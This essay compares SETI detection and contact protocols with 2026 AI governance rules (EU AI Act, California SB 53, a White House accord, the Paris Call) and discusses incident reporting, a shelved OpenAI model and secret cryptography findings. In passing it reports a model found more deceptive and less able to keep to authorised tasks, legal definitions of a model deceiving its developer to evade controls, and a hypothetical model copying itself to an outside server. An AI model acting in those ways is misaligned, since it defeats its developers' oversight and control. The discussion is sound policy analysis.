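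Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, complains that people neglect the danger alien AI might pose to humanity. AI from Earth could also endanger aliens. The forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes warning other civilisations by broadcast that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence that might try to spread by radio. Sending that warning would be messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), and the sender would have no more authority to speak for humanity than the people who beamed a toast to Altair.

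## Contact rules and AI rules compared

Governments have started to make rules for the companies that might build dangerous AI, though no law deals with warning aliens about it. The rules for the most capable models are all less than two years old and range from statutes with fines to joint statements with no deadlines. Some deal with the same problems as the contact rules, such as whom a developer must tell when something alarming happens.

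### The AI rules as they stand in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest AI law. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do serious damage across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who break them.

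California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

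The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's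 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is also voluntary, but it is international. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists the nine governments and nine companies that signed it on 9 November. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, more sharing of information about serious incidents, and ways to shut models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak.

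In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can give orders. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives every country a voice. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). States have not yet negotiated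 the framework or any of these first steps.

### Five questions

| Instrument | What triggers a duty | Who must be told, and how fast | Who may proceed | Who may stop it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAA Declaration (2026) | A confirmed detection | The public, scientists and the UN Secretary-General, "promptly" | Discoverers may announce, but should not reply before consultations end | Nobody | Nothing stated |
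| Outer Space Treaty, Article XI | Any activity in outer space | The same three audiences, as far as "feasible and practicable" | The state and the companies it authorises | Nobody, under this article | Other states can complain, but no court or inspector is provided |
| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk, or a serious incident | The Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, and its AI Office "without undue delay" after an incident | The developer, without prior approval | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
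| SB 53 | A new frontier model, or a critical safety incident | The public on release, the state emergency office within 15 days of discovering an incident, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer | Nobody | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Signing, with dates set later | Auditors and a board committee | The company | The company itself | No penalty |
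| Paris Call | Signing, or a serious incident | Governments and other companies, in a "timely" way | The company | The company, or national authorities under their own laws | No penalty |
| UN panel and dialogue | None for companies | Governments and the public, through reports and meetings | No rule | Nobody | Nothing |

### What triggers a duty

Under the IAA Declaration, the duty to tell the world begins only when the investigators agree on what they have found. The EU's main test is whether the computation used to train a model passes a threshold, and a developer knows that figure before it knows what the model can do. The test is crude, since a well-trained model could be dangerous below the threshold and a poorly trained one could be harmless above it. But nobody can delay the EU duty by disputing the evidence, as a few sceptics could in Case B.

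Under SB 53, a critical safety incident also triggers a duty to report. Such incidents include a death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

Article XI has the lowest threshold, because it covers the results of all space activities. This may be part of its problem, since the article does not distinguish discoveries that other governments urgently need to hear about from routine results.

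### Who hears, and how soon

The contact rules favour a wide audience and set no deadline, whereas the AI statutes require reports to officials within a time limit. SB 53 gives developers days or hours to report incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the EU Act interprets "undue delay" with specific limits, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

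If everyone followed the contact rules, people around the world would hear about a confirmed alien signal at about the same time as governments. Under the AI rules, a company could report an incident to the California governor's emergency office, and the public might never hear about it, including people who use the model every day.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June. They described a confidential process that gives the US federal government priority access to frontier AI. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because the details of a dangerous capability can help attackers, but it is harder to see why the procedure itself has to be secret.

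### Who may go ahead, and who can stop it

Sending a radio message to another star requires a government licence for the transmitter, but none of the AI instruments in the table requires a company to get a licence before releasing a powerful AI model. These instruments also contain no counterpart to the IAA reply clause, such as a request that developers wait for international consultations.

Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No institution has a comparable power over a reply to aliens. The Commission's power works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has let people download the model, a recall does little about the copies they already have, much as a radio message can't be taken back once it is sent.

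Under the Paris Call, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages fills a gap, since a model can do harm before release. But the text lets each company decide when to use the mechanism.

American officials may have more power over AI than any of these documents suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. If he is right, the strongest veto over American AI has no published criteria, and people outside the United States have no say in how officials use it. If one government screened replies to aliens on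 everyone's behalf, people in other countries would likewise have no say.

### What a breach costs

A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of that company's turnover and matters mainly because of the bad publicity.

SB 53 cleverly makes a large developer's own promises enforceable, because the developer can be fined for breaking the framework it published. But a company can avoid these fines by promising very little.

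The White House Accord carries no penalty for a missed deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, so it has the same legal force as the IAA Declaration. It may have more effect in practice because the six companies signed it by name, whereas nobody signed the IAA's 2026 text. The companies also agreed to specific dates and have to deal with the same government on many other matters.

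### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

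OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. None of the published rules required it to hold the model back, and bad test results would probably not have counted as a reportable incident in California or the EU. VandeHei does not name the models that officials rejected, so there is no public evidence that the government was involved in this decision.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model looks responsible, and it is some evidence that a company will give up a planned launch for safety reasons. But it is weak evidence that companies can be left to decide, because a company that applies its own standards can also use them to justify a release, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the standards had slipped. OpenAI's restraint also doesn't bind other developers, and as with messages to aliens, a mistake by one of them is enough to cause harm.

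OpenAI can release a model in stages, an option that a person replying to aliens by radio lacks. In early September, it announced a broad release of an earlier Astra model that had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At first only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The contents of an alien message could also be released in stages.

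### The cryptography findings and an alien message

A closer parallel to an alien message came up in December, when two AI companies had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge. In July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two new attacks that its researchers found with the company's AI model Claude. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic described both openly because neither affected any system in use.

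The later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

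It is less clear what the government asked for. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters' sources then said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google's had almost stopped in November, and that the NSA wanted to see significant findings first (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei writes that the administration asked for a pause but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their statement, the companies don't mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop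 adversaries from making the same discoveries.

If the team in Case A decoded part of its signal and found what looked like a method for breaking encryption, it would face a similar choice. It could not take the method back after publishing it. Keeping it secret might not work for long, because other people could record the same signal, just as two companies found their weaknesses separately. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) uses the headline quotation "No way to maintain a monopoly over math" to describe this difficulty.

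Under the IAA Declaration, the discoverers' report should include "any detected information content", which points towards publication. Another principle in the Declaration mentions "precautionary protocols" for protecting the evidence but does not explain them, so a team that wanted to withhold a dangerous passage would have to work out its own procedure.

Unlike that team, Anthropic and OpenAI knew what harm their findings could do, who needed time to prepare, and what remedy to recommend. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the case for secrecy will get weaker as other organisations do the same. Most alien messages would come with neither this knowledge nor such a timetable. If nobody can say what a passage would enable or how people could protect themselves, a government could use the same vague worry to justify secrecy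 for fifty years.

A sensible rule would therefore be to announce the message immediately and withhold only passages that reviewers can link to a specific danger. Each restriction should have an expiry date, and anyone who wanted to renew it would have to give reasons.

The choice of reviewers matters just as much. Encryption protects people in every country, but the two companies describe consulting only the US government. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US bodies responsible for cyber policy, codebreaking and infrastructure security, told the public on 2 December that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not say which. In an emergency, the companies could reasonably go first to a government with the expertise and ability to act, but there might be plenty of time after an alien message to include others.

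The episode also shows how hard it is to reveal part of a secret and hide the rest. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what experts said about the undisclosed details. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the weakness might affect a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same. Others warned that people were reading too much into the advisories. If a government announced an alien message but withheld its source, astronomers could similarly guess the source by watching where large telescopes pointed.

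Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have been sworn to secrecy and could lose access to information if they speak. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. People outside the companies and the security agencies could then tell the public how worried to be, though there would still be a case for hiding a working attack.

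### What AI governance could take from SETI

The most useful practice AI governance could borrow is independent verification. Suppose a developer believes that its new model tried to copy itself to an outside server. Under a rule modelled on the IAA's, a second group would examine the logs and rerun the episode with its own methods. The developer would call the behaviour confirmed only if the second group agreed. This would make it harder to exaggerate or hide a danger. The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standards, but not by how much or whether another laboratory would have reached the same conclusion.

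The signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, a company could learn of a weakness that another company found and look for it in its own models.

SETI researchers are also unusually good at publishing their mistakes. Sheikh and colleagues' account of blc1 is a good example. Guterres wants something similar for AI. In Barbados he said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Existing AI law rarely requires companies to report near misses.

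The IAA's rule about keeping evidence in two places would be easy to adapt to AI incidents. Most of the evidence after an incident is on the developer's own computers, and the developer has an interest in what investigators conclude, so keeping a second copy with an independent custodian would be an inexpensive safeguard.

However, an AI company should warn the authorities as soon as it suspects an emergency, without waiting for confirmation, and tell the public more once others have checked the facts. Researchers took about a year to go from noticing the blc1 signal to publishing a full explanation, but a developer that has lost control of a model may have only hours to act.

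### What SETI could take from AI governance

SETI has principles for reporting a discovery but no deadline and no official responsible for receiving reports and following up on late ones. A law modelled on SB 53 could require any observatory or space company in a state's jurisdiction to report a confirmed technosignature within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the discovery might endanger people.

The law would matter most in Case C, where the company has a commercial reason to say nothing about the probe and its home state already has to supervise the mission. In Case A, the team would probably want to publish anyway. But if the donor asked for silence, the team could answer that the law did not allow it.

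Such a law should differ from the Californian model by requiring the discoverer to inform the public and the UN Secretary-General on the same day. If reports went confidentially to a national office, that government would get a head start. The 1989 IAA text carried the same risk because it asked discoverers to inform their national authorities, a request the IAA dropped in 2010.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Under the IAA Declaration, institutions should protect their researchers from "negative professional repercussions". This is little help to an astronomer whose own institution wants to conceal the discovery and who therefore needs someone else to provide that protection.

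Outside evaluators could fill another gap, since discoverers now judge whether their own evidence for a detection is credible, although they have the most to gain from a positive answer. The International Astronomical Union could name a small group of signal-processing experts in advance, and discoverers could give them the raw data before making an announcement. The White House Accord is a poor model for choosing these experts because it has each company hire its own auditor. An evaluator picked by the discoverers would be less convincing than one the Union appointed before anyone knew there was a signal.

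### Why the rules may not transfer

SETI is open partly because astronomers want to share their news. A confirmed detection would make the discoverers famous, whereas an AI company that reports an incident is usually admitting a failure. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, as they prepared to sell shares to the public, had to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe. A company in that position has a strong incentive to define an "incident" as narrowly as the law allows. A detailed report may also show competitors how a model works. Nobody knows whether SETI researchers would be as open if they had to announce something embarrassing, or if a signal contained engineering knowledge worth billions.

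Rivalry between states is probably a bigger obstacle. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as part of American policy. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' cryptography work. For those officials, telling every government on the same day would be the disaster they want to prevent. Guterres's framework would achieve little without the support of the leading AI powers, and neither the United States nor China signed even the non-binding Paris Call.

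Rivalry over AI could also spread to SETI. If a state copied its AI reporting system for SETI, the first official to hear about an alien signal might work for a security agency. Even if the agency had good reasons to examine the signal before anyone else, foreign governments would have reason to distrust its motives.

AI companies also release models too often for a procedure built around a single announcement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and was selling a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026). A peer-reviewed report on the first model might have appeared after most people had lost interest in it, whereas the star in Case A would still be there after a slow review. AI needs regular reports, such as the summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from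 their internal use of models.

Nobody has used the IAA's rules for a confirmed detection. With blc1, researchers tested only the early stages of an older version. No team has yet had to reach agreement under pressure from a government, or inform the UN while rivals raced to decode a message. The AI rules are also largely unproven, since the EU has been able to fine developers for only four months and the first deadline under the White House Accord is still weeks away. But companies will release new models under those rules in 2027, and regulators will see fairly soon which rules fail, while astronomers may have to wait decades to test theirs.
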